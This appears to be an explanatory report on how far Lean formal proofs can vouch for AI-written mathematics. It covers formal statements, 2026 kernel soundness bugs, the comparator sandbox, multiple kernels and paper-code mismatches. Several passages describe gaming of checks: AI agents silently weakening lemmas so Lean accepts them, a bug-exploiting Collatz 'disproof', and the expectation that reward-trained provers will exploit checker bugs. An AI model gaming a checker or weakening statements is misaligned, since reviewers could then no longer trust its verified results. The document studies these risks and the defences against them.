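Supporters of formal proof can reply that a reader only needs to check the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. Kontorovich had this in mind when he said he would welcome AI papers whose formal statements he could read and confirm. The reply is plainly right for Fermat's Last Theorem. Even for the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions make up only about one in every 7,700 lines of Axiom's code.

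In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that the definitions behind a statement can be as hard to get right as a large piece of software. They give the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition that excludes them.

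Lean would have helped Euler with part of this problem. If his definition had allowed picture frames, the formula would have been false, and he could not have completed a formal proof. If it had covered only pyramids, Lean would have accepted the proof, and a reader would have had to notice that the theorem leaves out cubes. The objection is therefore strongest against definitions that are too narrow. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians never finish refining their definitions. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification disprove this prediction.

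Their objection matters most when a statement relies on many new definitions that only an AI has written. The reader then has to check all of those definitions, and a referee who knows the field may understand the paper's own statement much faster than the code.

Short statements can also mislead mathematicians who don't know Lean's conventions. The expression `1 / 2 * 2` equals 1 if Lean treats the numbers as fractions, but 0 if it treats them as natural numbers, because it then rounds 1/2 down to 0. In one of the Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's collection, a misplaced parenthesis changed the statement's meaning.

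The work also grows with the number of statements that matter. The final dataset for the logic textbook that Feng and colleagues formalized has 327 definitions, theorems and other items. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. In one case, an agent overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition, so the resulting rule of logic allowed false conclusions. Lean accepted the definition. Another agent later got stuck on a theorem that used it and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert eventually found the missing condition.

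People can save time by checking a statement before anyone has proved it. When solutions to the Jacobian conjecture (about polynomial maps) and the Hopf problem (about the six-dimensional sphere) appeared in 2026, Google DeepMind's collection already contained statements of both problems. Formal proofs of those statements confirmed the results. OpenAI also took its Navier–Stokes statement from the collection and changed only technical details such as labels and notation. The statement covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, both of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid.

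In these cases, nobody had to wait for experts to write and review a new formal statement. A comparator can confirm that the proof matches the stored statement. But the collection covers only 1,642 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and many research papers prove theorems that nobody had stated in advance.

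## Can the checking program accept a false proof?

It can. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but the proof was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The last of Buzzard's four questions in Xena is whether a proof exploits such a bug.

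A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and one is enough to prove anything. If a kernel accepts 0 = 1, for instance, multiplying both sides by *a* − *b* gives 0 = *a* − *b*, so any two numbers are equal. A bug in an obscure part of the kernel can therefore produce a false proof in any field of mathematics, at least if someone deliberately exploits it.

### What a reader has to trust

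Even if the formal statement is right, a reader has to trust the kernel, the logic it implements, the software it runs on and the computer. Most of Lean can have bugs without causing a false proof to be accepted. For example, the tactic `grind` could mistake two ways of writing the same string of bits for two different values. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) reports that this once led to a wrong proof, which the kernel rejected.

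A small kernel gives experts less code to inspect and makes it practical for other people to write their own version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, objects that systems like Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels, such as recursive data types. The natural numbers are a simple example of such a type, since each one is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for these definitions, including very complicated ones, and the Collatz bug was in these rules. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, derives the same kinds of definition from a few axioms. A mistake in the derivation then can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel checks that too. Paulson concedes that deriving definitions this way is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

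The logic itself could also be inconsistent. Lean uses a form of type theory, while most mathematicians think in terms of set theory. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and a version of that logic back into set theory. The translation back into set theory needs extra axioms, which say that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in the type theory would give a contradiction in this stronger set theory, and logicians have studied such theories for decades without finding one. Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can prove a theory of this kind consistent without assuming something beyond it, so mathematicians will always have to place some trust in the axioms.

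The kernel also depends on the compiler that turned it into machine code and on the runtime that manages its memory. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes running a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean on many unusual inputs. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. Arithmetic with very large numbers also relies on a library called GMP. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older ones can, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

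Some proofs rely on the compiler even more directly. To save time on a large calculation, an author can have Lean run a compiled program and accept its answer without a step-by-step proof. Each such calculation adds an axiom with `_native` in its name, which the `#print axioms` command lists. Independent checkers cannot check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

Hardware can fail too, for instance when a bit flips in memory. A random error is much more likely to crash the check or make it reject a valid proof than to make it accept a false one, and running the check on a second machine removes most of the remaining doubt.

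### Soundness bugs found in 2026

Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before people used AI to look for them. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, started a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0. But Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026.

People using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq that year. On August 24, two Rocq faults received public vulnerability numbers, which security teams use to track software flaws. Red Hat (2026) places one in the code that checks recursive definitions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) reports public exploit code for the other but, as of November 21, no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

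On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Kumar published his Collatz "disproof" three days later. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) writes that Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem on July 28, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The kernel had skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of data type. The Lean team proposed a fix an hour after the report.

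Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Lean 4.34, released on September 14, fixed another three soundness issues that he had found with OpenAI's internal models and reported. In one, the kernel's result for a query could depend on earlier queries. In another, the kernel failed to reject an expression that made no sense. The third was a memory fault in the runtime, which an attacker could exploit only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

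Lean's release notes from July 22 to September 14 describe eight soundness bugs and one possible case. That is a lot for less than eight weeks, but all of them required a deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing ordinary Lean code would be extremely unlikely to hit one by accident.

A proof that no person has read calls for more caution. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the checker, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is a precaution, since an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a bug in the checker instead.

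### How comparator checks an untrusted proof

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics, but an attacker could use them to change the apparent meaning of a theorem or tamper with Lean itself. The check marks in the editor don't protect against this. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them in a screenshot beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company had found a fault outside the kernel, in a basic function for cutting up text. Lean 4.34 fixes it.

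Comparator avoids such tricks by keeping the submitted code away from the final check:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep the code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the proof as plain data, which cannot run any code.
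4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

For example, comparator rejects a valid proof about even numbers if the solution has quietly redefined "even" as three times a whole number.

This stops dishonest code but can miss a bug in the kernel, because a kernel still has to check the exported proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that people could exploit the Collatz bug even through comparator. An earlier version of the Lean manual said that comparator would recheck the proof with Lean's own kernel, and Reservoir describes checking with an outside kernel as optional. The current manual recommends the `--paranoid` setting, which runs several kernels, for any proof that might be malicious. It now also lists "unaligned AI" as an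 example of a high-risk situation, alongside proof competitions with large rewards.

Comparator itself could also have a bug, and so could its sandbox.

### When a second checker helps

The main outside checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean. The table shows how each checker handled the bugs of summer 2026. A dash means Lean's developers did not report a result.

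| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz bug | Did not have it, but an older version had another bug that let the proof through | Had the same bug |
| Mistakes OpenAI found by August 1 | Caught all of them | — |
| Answers that depend on earlier questions | Caught both known exploits | — |
| Failure to reject a senseless expression | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
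| Memory fault in the runtime | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel. Nanoda made the check that Lean skipped but missed a different one. Nanoda's developers had fixed that mistake a week before the Lean report, so only people with an outdated copy were at risk. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

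Paulson wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only for the spare to break down as well. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes OpenAI found. Because those mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, they show that nanoda would have stopped certain false proofs, but not that it has ever exposed one in real work.

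A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on whether checkers share faults. Suppose each checker has a chance *q* of accepting a particular false proof because of a fault of its own, and there is a chance *c* of a fault that all of them share. The chance that *n* checkers all accept the proof is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ.

With *q* at 1 percent, the results are as follows.

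| Number of checkers | No shared faults (*c* = 0) | Shared fault with *c* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

Each additional checker makes accepting a false proof 100 times less likely if the checkers have no faults in common. When they do share faults, a second checker still helps a lot, but a third hardly helps at all.

Real attacks are worse than this because an attacker chooses which faults to combine. The Collatz proof was built to trigger two unrelated bugs at once. Using several checkers helps against such a proof only if at least one has no bug the attacker can use.

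The number of available checkers can also overstate how many are independent. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, but some are variants of others. For example, the site lists *sonanoda*, an experimental checker that started as a copy of nanoda and takes a shortcut in one kind of comparison. It rejected all 49 bad proofs in the site's tests, but it probably shares most of nanoda's undiscovered faults.

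### Checkers with a proof of their own

A more ambitious defense is to prove that a checker has no soundness bugs. Paulson recommends Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with such a proof. Lean has had a checker with such a proof, con-leche, since October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

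The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a model, a structure in which they all hold. No structure satisfies 0 = 1, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", as long as the set theory is consistent and the compiler and runtime work correctly.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that proof is wrong, it must exploit a bug in the official kernel, and so far exploiting such bugs has taken deliberate effort. Someone who suspects Claude of such an effort would have to rely on Breitner's supervision.

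To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, so the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. Lean now comes with both of them, as well as nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all five.

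The extra safety adds little checking time for a library of ordinary size. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians could check it with con-leche right away.

Very large proofs are more of a problem. De Moura mentions a formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that is over 50 million lines long, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far, and that Lean will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed. Until then, the longest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, may also be the hardest to check with several kernels.

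### A $256 bet

Two specialists in formal methods have publicly bet $256, for the winner's chosen charity, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must claim a significant result, pass comparator and receive attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The one who bet that it will happen wins if those programmers or others need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which may be a subtle error in the formal statement or a bug in Lean.

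Both expect some AI system to try to cheat. The one who bets on a successful deception argues that companies will train models heavily on Lean proofs, rewarding them for every proof that passes, and that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. As models improve, their tricks may become too clever for a quick expert review to catch. In May, de Moura (2026) similarly warned in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that such agents "will exploit every shortcut".

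The other bettor, who reviews Lean code professionally, thinks the experts will be quick enough. Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof at every stage, from the source code to the exported data, and a trick that works at one stage tends to look odd at another. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz code produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code.

So far the danger is mostly theoretical. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring about present models, but a bet on the next year also depends on models that don't exist yet. The bet's terms also cover misformalization, which checking a proof with several kernels can't detect, so the first bettor could win even if Lean's kernels had no bugs.

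### Has anyone had to withdraw a theorem?

No accepted theorem appears to have depended on a kernel bug. De Moura's postmortem and the release notes describing the 2026 bugs mention no such theorem. The Collatz "disproof" never became an accepted result, and Gopinathan traced the bug within three days.

The best evidence comes from Mathlib, because con-leche checks the whole library successfully and should have rejected any proof that relied on a bug in the official kernel. Proofs outside Mathlib have had less scrutiny, and some may never have been checked by a second kernel.

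A kernel bug is also easier to recover from than a careless referee. Once the developers have fixed it, anyone can run old proofs through the new version, which takes minutes for Mathlib and hours for a proof as long as Anthropic's first Fermat proof. Any proof that relied on the bug then fails, so mathematicians know which ones to look at again. If a journal learns that one of its referees skipped the difficult parts, somebody has to reread every paper that referee reviewed.

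## Is an AI-written proof with errors still useful if a formal proof repairs it?

A formal proof can establish the theorem in a faulty paper without correcting the paper's errors. Mathematicians can then cite the theorem despite those errors, but before using a lemma or method from the paper, they still have to check the written proof or find out whether the formal proof follows it.

An AI-written paper and its Lean code can differ because they are separate texts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the company produced both for ten results it announced in August 2026. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Every argument went through two rewrites, either of which could add or remove a mistake.

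### Why the mistakes might not matter

If a formal statement expresses the intended theorem and its formal proof is valid, the theorem is true no matter how many mistakes the paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues, who criticize much else about AI formalization, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, even though the lemmas and arguments in the paper may not be.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof of one of OpenAI's ten results was correct because it came with a Lean formalization, although he had not yet digested the proof. The result is about games in which two players who share entangled particles answer questions without talking to each other. If they can't win such a game every time, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016.

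Yuen was disappointed with the paper. It explains the routine setup at length, then introduces the crucial step deep in the text as if it were obvious. He writes that he normally gets suspicious when he reads a paper like this. The Lean proof gave him a reason to believe the theorem anyway.

A faulty written proof may often have supplied the idea for the formal one, since a plan with one bad step is much better than no plan. But an AI system that can repair a proof may also be able to find one by itself. If so, its success is poor evidence that the written proof helped or was right.

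A small calculation shows how this depends on the AI system. Take only papers whose theorems are true, and suppose that a share *c* of them have a correct written proof. The system manages to formalize the theorem with probability *a* if the written proof is correct and *b* if it is wrong. Among the papers it formalizes, the share with a correct written proof is

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

The table uses invented values, with *c* at 80 percent and *a* at 90 percent.

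| Chance of success when the written proof is wrong (*b*) | Formalized papers with a correct written proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 80% |

A system that can only follow the paper gets stuck on every mistake, so its success is strong evidence that the paper's proof is correct. If a system succeeds just as often when the paper's proof is wrong, as in the last row, the share of papers with correct proofs stays at the initial 80 percent. As AI provers improve, a formal proof therefore becomes weaker evidence that the accompanying paper's proof is correct, but it remains equally strong evidence for the theorem.

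### A wrong proof of a true inequality

Bastounis and colleagues tried this on a theorem that a school student could check. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. Then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every real number *x* ≥ −1.

Their deliberately wrong proof relies on factoring the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative for these values of *x*. The factorization is wrong because the product is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

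They gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as Lean code that compiles. It returned a valid proof that uses the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 isn't negative either if *x* ≥ −1. In Lean, the corrected argument can be as short as this:

```lean
theorem poly_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ -1) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
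  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` confirms the factorization by multiplying it out. If someone types the wrong factorization, `ring` fails and Lean rejects the proof, so a literal translation would have exposed the mistake. But ChatGPT's translation was not literal, so a user who checked only whether the code compiled would not learn that the written proof was wrong.

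The written proof is partly right. Its plan was to factor the polynomial and look at the signs of the factors, and the Lean proof does the same. Moving the exponent from one factor to the other is enough to correct the whole argument, including the remark that both factors are nonnegative.

### A repair, a different proof or a weaker claim

Not every translation stays so close to the original. The table shows what can happen to a written argument on its way into Lean.

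| What the AI system does | Example | What Lean leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs a step | The polynomial, with the exponent moved | The faulty step as printed |
| Finds a different proof | The matrix theorem below | The entire written argument |
| Proves a weaker claim | An estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper | The stronger claim and its proof |

The matrix theorem, also from Bastounis and colleagues, is that if a matrix *A* of real numbers is symmetric, the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. Their written proof is correct this time. It shows that this trace equals the sum of the squares of *A*'s eigenvalues.

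ChatGPT's Lean proof shows, without using eigenvalues, that the trace equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in *A*. For example, the two-by-two matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

Both proofs are correct, but the Lean proof would have been equally valid if the written one had contained an error about eigenvalues, so Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

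Readers have to compare the formal main theorem with the paper's version, so they can easily notice if it has been replaced by a weaker claim. A weaker lemma is much easier to miss, because readers can trust the main theorem without reading the lemmas.

### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company has published both the paper and the Lean code, so outsiders can compare them. Bastounis and colleagues compared two of the paper's estimates with the code and found that neither matches its closest counterpart there.

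#### Four derivatives or five

A lemma in the paper starts with a smooth function *F* and solves the equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The solution must not vary too wildly, so the lemma bounds its derivatives in terms of those of *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The two versions are

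- paper: ‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* do not depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because only someone who can bound one more derivative of *F* can apply it.

The reason is a small difference in how the two proofs sum over frequencies. The paper breaks *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can magnify it by another (1 + |*k*|)ᵐ. But a bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* means that the original wave was at most a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|)ᵐ⁺⁴. The product of these three factors is a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that sums 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴ instead, so it needs a bound on one more derivative of *F*.

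The paper's bound therefore looks right, but the evidence for it is the calculation in the previous paragraph, not the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the bound is false, and they explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The extra derivative did not harm the main theorem, since the formal proof is complete without the sharper estimate.

#### The pressure estimate

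The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of an equation must be the same. The paper takes the difference *w* between their velocities and shows that it is zero. On the way, it bounds the effect of pressure at a distance *R*. If *B* measures the size of *w* and *A* measures how quickly *w* changes from place to place, the bounds are

- paper: (*C*/*R*) × [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) × *B*^(3/4)]
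- Lean: *C* × [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) × *B*^(3/4)]

Only the last terms of the two bounds agree, and the paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean bound because *A* appears only in the Lean bound. Once the proof is finished, *w*, *A* and *B* are all zero. The paper's bound is then 0, while the Lean bound is *C*/*R*², which only approaches 0 as *R* grows.

This time the arguments differ substantially. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators that relate pressure to velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators. This requires an extra derivative, which is where *A* comes from. Perhaps the model avoided the published theorem because Lean would not accept a citation, so the model would have had to prove the theorem first.

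#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader might reasonably think it includes every numbered lemma. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others.

They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the two passages, and it reported each mismatch after a little over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches by hand was slow because someone had to follow both the paper and the code in detail. The researchers expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but have made only a preliminary examination so far.

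### Could a program guarantee that the two proofs match?

An AI system usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the given statement. This process does not check whether the Lean proof follows the paper's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the finished Lean proof back into ordinary language and comparing the two texts is not a full remedy, because someone then has to check both the new translation and the comparison. They also argue that no program can solve the problem in general.

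Their argument starts with a strange textbook exercise. Its author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial, but it makes sense only if *n* exists. For the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, no such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution.

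Lean can still accept a translation of this exercise. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, although the textbook defines no such number. In the code, *n* is then 0 and *r* is 1, and Lean proves that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

A faithful translator would have to refuse, so it would need to know whether *n* exists. The researchers prove that no program can determine this for every polynomial if the equations have nine or more unknowns besides *n*. Even a program with the answers to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, could not do it. The task gets harder without limit as the definition of *n* gets more complicated. The researchers therefore describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

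The theorem rules out less than this phrase suggests. It applies to a translator that must reach the right verdict on every possible text, which human referees can't do either. A practical translator can refuse a definition until somebody proves that the object it describes exists. Mathlib has an alternative function for the smallest number with a given property, `Nat.find`, which requires such a proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will sometimes have to report that it cannot reach a verdict.

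The Navier–Stokes mismatches are better evidence of a practical problem. They arose because the model did not have to follow the paper, and they are unrelated to undecidable equations.

### When people write the repairs down

Formalization improved written proofs long before AI could formalize them alone. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin's team took up Peter Scholze's challenge to formalize a proof and, as de Moura reports, had to make only minor corrections to it. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

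de Moura also mentions a mathematician who had assumed that *n* is greater than 2, while one step of his proof needed *n* − 3 to be positive. That fails when *n* is 3. Lean would not accept the step, and he added a footnote to the published paper. Anyone who reads the paper now benefits from the formal proof, even if they never look at the code.

AI agents can do the same if people make them report what they change. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FormalFlow, that does this. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can learn by questioning two powerful but untrustworthy provers who share entangled particles. Its proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers come from a polynomial. The analysis of an earlier version had a gap that affected the original proof of MIP\* = RE, so researchers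 replaced that version with a weaker one.

FormalFlow's agents formalized the proof that the replacement test works, writing all 126,367 lines of code in 63 days. Whenever an agent found a mismatch between the paper and the formal proof, it recorded the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed correction. The people in charge then decided whether to correct the paper or the code.

This produced 25 notes. Some exposed mistakes in the formalization, but others led to corrections of the published proof. In one step, the paper replaces one quantum measurement with another and keeps the same error bound, although the proposition it cites adds an error term. The published theorem also lacked two conditions, including that a number *k* must be positive. The theorem still holds with these conditions added, and FormalFlow later improved the theorem's final error bound.

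#### Lemmas that avoided the hard part

In the same project, agents changed two lemmas without anyone noticing at first, and Lean accepted both. In one, the paper proves that two expressions for an operator are equal, but an agent defined the operator as one of them, so the part that needed proof became true by definition. In the other, the code assumed the existence of the object that the lemma was supposed to construct.

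On April 29, 114 of the 283 statements the team was tracking were still incomplete in some way, though the project seemed nearly finished because only the main theorem still contained a `sorry`. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. The agents filled in the last one on May 23.

These mistakes were found because the altered lemmas were too weak to prove the main theorem. The Navier–Stokes estimate with five derivatives was strong enough for its purpose, so the completed proof gave nobody a reason to look at it. Assembling a formal proof exposes a lemma that is too weak for the theorem, but not one that is weaker than the paper's version and still strong enough for the theorem.

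Keeping the code close to the paper took a lot of reviewing. Lu and colleagues counted 21,651 comments and reports by people and programs, and 55 percent of them concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper.

### An error that was never in the paper

Critics can also report mistakes that don't exist. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the papers behind OpenAI's ten August results, all of which had complete Lean proofs. An early audit had reported a reversed condition in the quantum games proof that Yuen discussed.

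The proof picks copies of the game one at a time. If *D* is the set of copies picked so far, out of *n*, it uses the condition

(1/(*n* − |*D*|)) × Σ P(players lose copy *i*, given that they won all copies in *D*) > *δ*,

where the sum runs over the copies outside *D*. In words, the players' average chance of losing one of the remaining copies is greater than *δ*. The paper writes "lose" as "win" with a bar over it. The auditors had worked from text that a program extracted from the PDF, and the program had dropped the bar. They therefore read a condition on the chance of winning.

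OpenAI's paper did not contain the altered formula, although the auditors' objection to that condition was sensible and one could construct a counterexample to the formula. The auditors have since withdrawn the claim, and their revised audit lists no confirmed mathematical error in this proof.

The Lean proof could not have settled the dispute by itself. The theorem would have been true, and its formal proof valid, even if the paper had printed the condition the wrong way round, so the auditors had to look at the typeset page.

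Reviewers still disagree about another of the ten results, OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture is about how large a convex shape can be if its center of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check independently, though that reviewer found no counterexample to any of them.

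Sienicki and Sienicki classify this case as "verification incomplete", which seems right for the written proof. The theorem itself has a formal proof, so someone who wants to cite it doesn't have to wait for the revisions.

### What other mathematicians can still use

How much a formal proof helps depends on what someone wants to take from the paper.

| Use | Does the formal proof support it? |
|---|---|
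| Cite the main theorem | Yes, if the formal statement is right |
| Cite a lemma | Only if the code proves the same lemma |
| Adapt the written method | Only if the formal proof uses the same method |
| Build on the Lean code | Yes, whatever the paper contains |

Citing the theorem is the safest of these uses, because a new paper that relies on it isn't affected by the mistakes in the old one. By contrast, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October had no Lean code, so when their arguments failed, nobody could cite their theorems.

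Citing a lemma is riskier than citing the main theorem. Suppose a mathematician studies a function with exactly *m* + 4 derivatives and wants to cite the Navier–Stokes paper's estimate. The Lean version does not apply to that function, so they have to check the paper's calculation themselves. A formal proof of the main theorem also does not verify a paper's other claims, and some of the papers that OpenAI revised in October already had such a proof.

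#### Borrowing the method

Mathematicians often care more about a method than about the theorem it first proved. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) improved OpenAI's result on quantum games. Both results bound the best players' chance of winning many copies of a game, using the probability *ε* that they lose a single copy. Song reduced the exponent of *ε* in the bound from 13 to 3. If *ε* is 0.1, then *ε*³ is ten billion times as large as *ε*¹³, so the new bound is far stronger for games that players nearly always win.

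In one part of the argument, Song's proof replaces a randomly shifted grid with smoother labels. To make such a change, a person has to understand what the grid was for, not just know that the theorem is true.

The same is true of OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to find different examples, while Kun and Thom examined how the construction works and derived new groups from it. Such work also tests the original method, because applying it to a new case may expose a hidden mistake, but it doesn't check the paper line by line.

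#### Building on the code

A formal proof always contains a correct method. De Moura quotes Terence Tao on a project whose team had formalized a theorem with the constant 12 when a new paper improved the constant to 11. The team changed the number in the main theorem and ran Lean again. About 90 percent of the code still worked, and Lean's error messages showed which parts didn't.

So if a paper's argument is wrong, a reader who knows Lean may still find a good one in the code, but they have to recognize the main idea among a great many routine steps. For a proof as long as OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest, it might be quicker to ask an AI system to write a new explanation, though somebody would then have to check that too.

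### Tools that follow the written proof

Lean has no built-in way to tell whether a proof follows a particular text. Its logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Several new tools therefore add their own checks for this.

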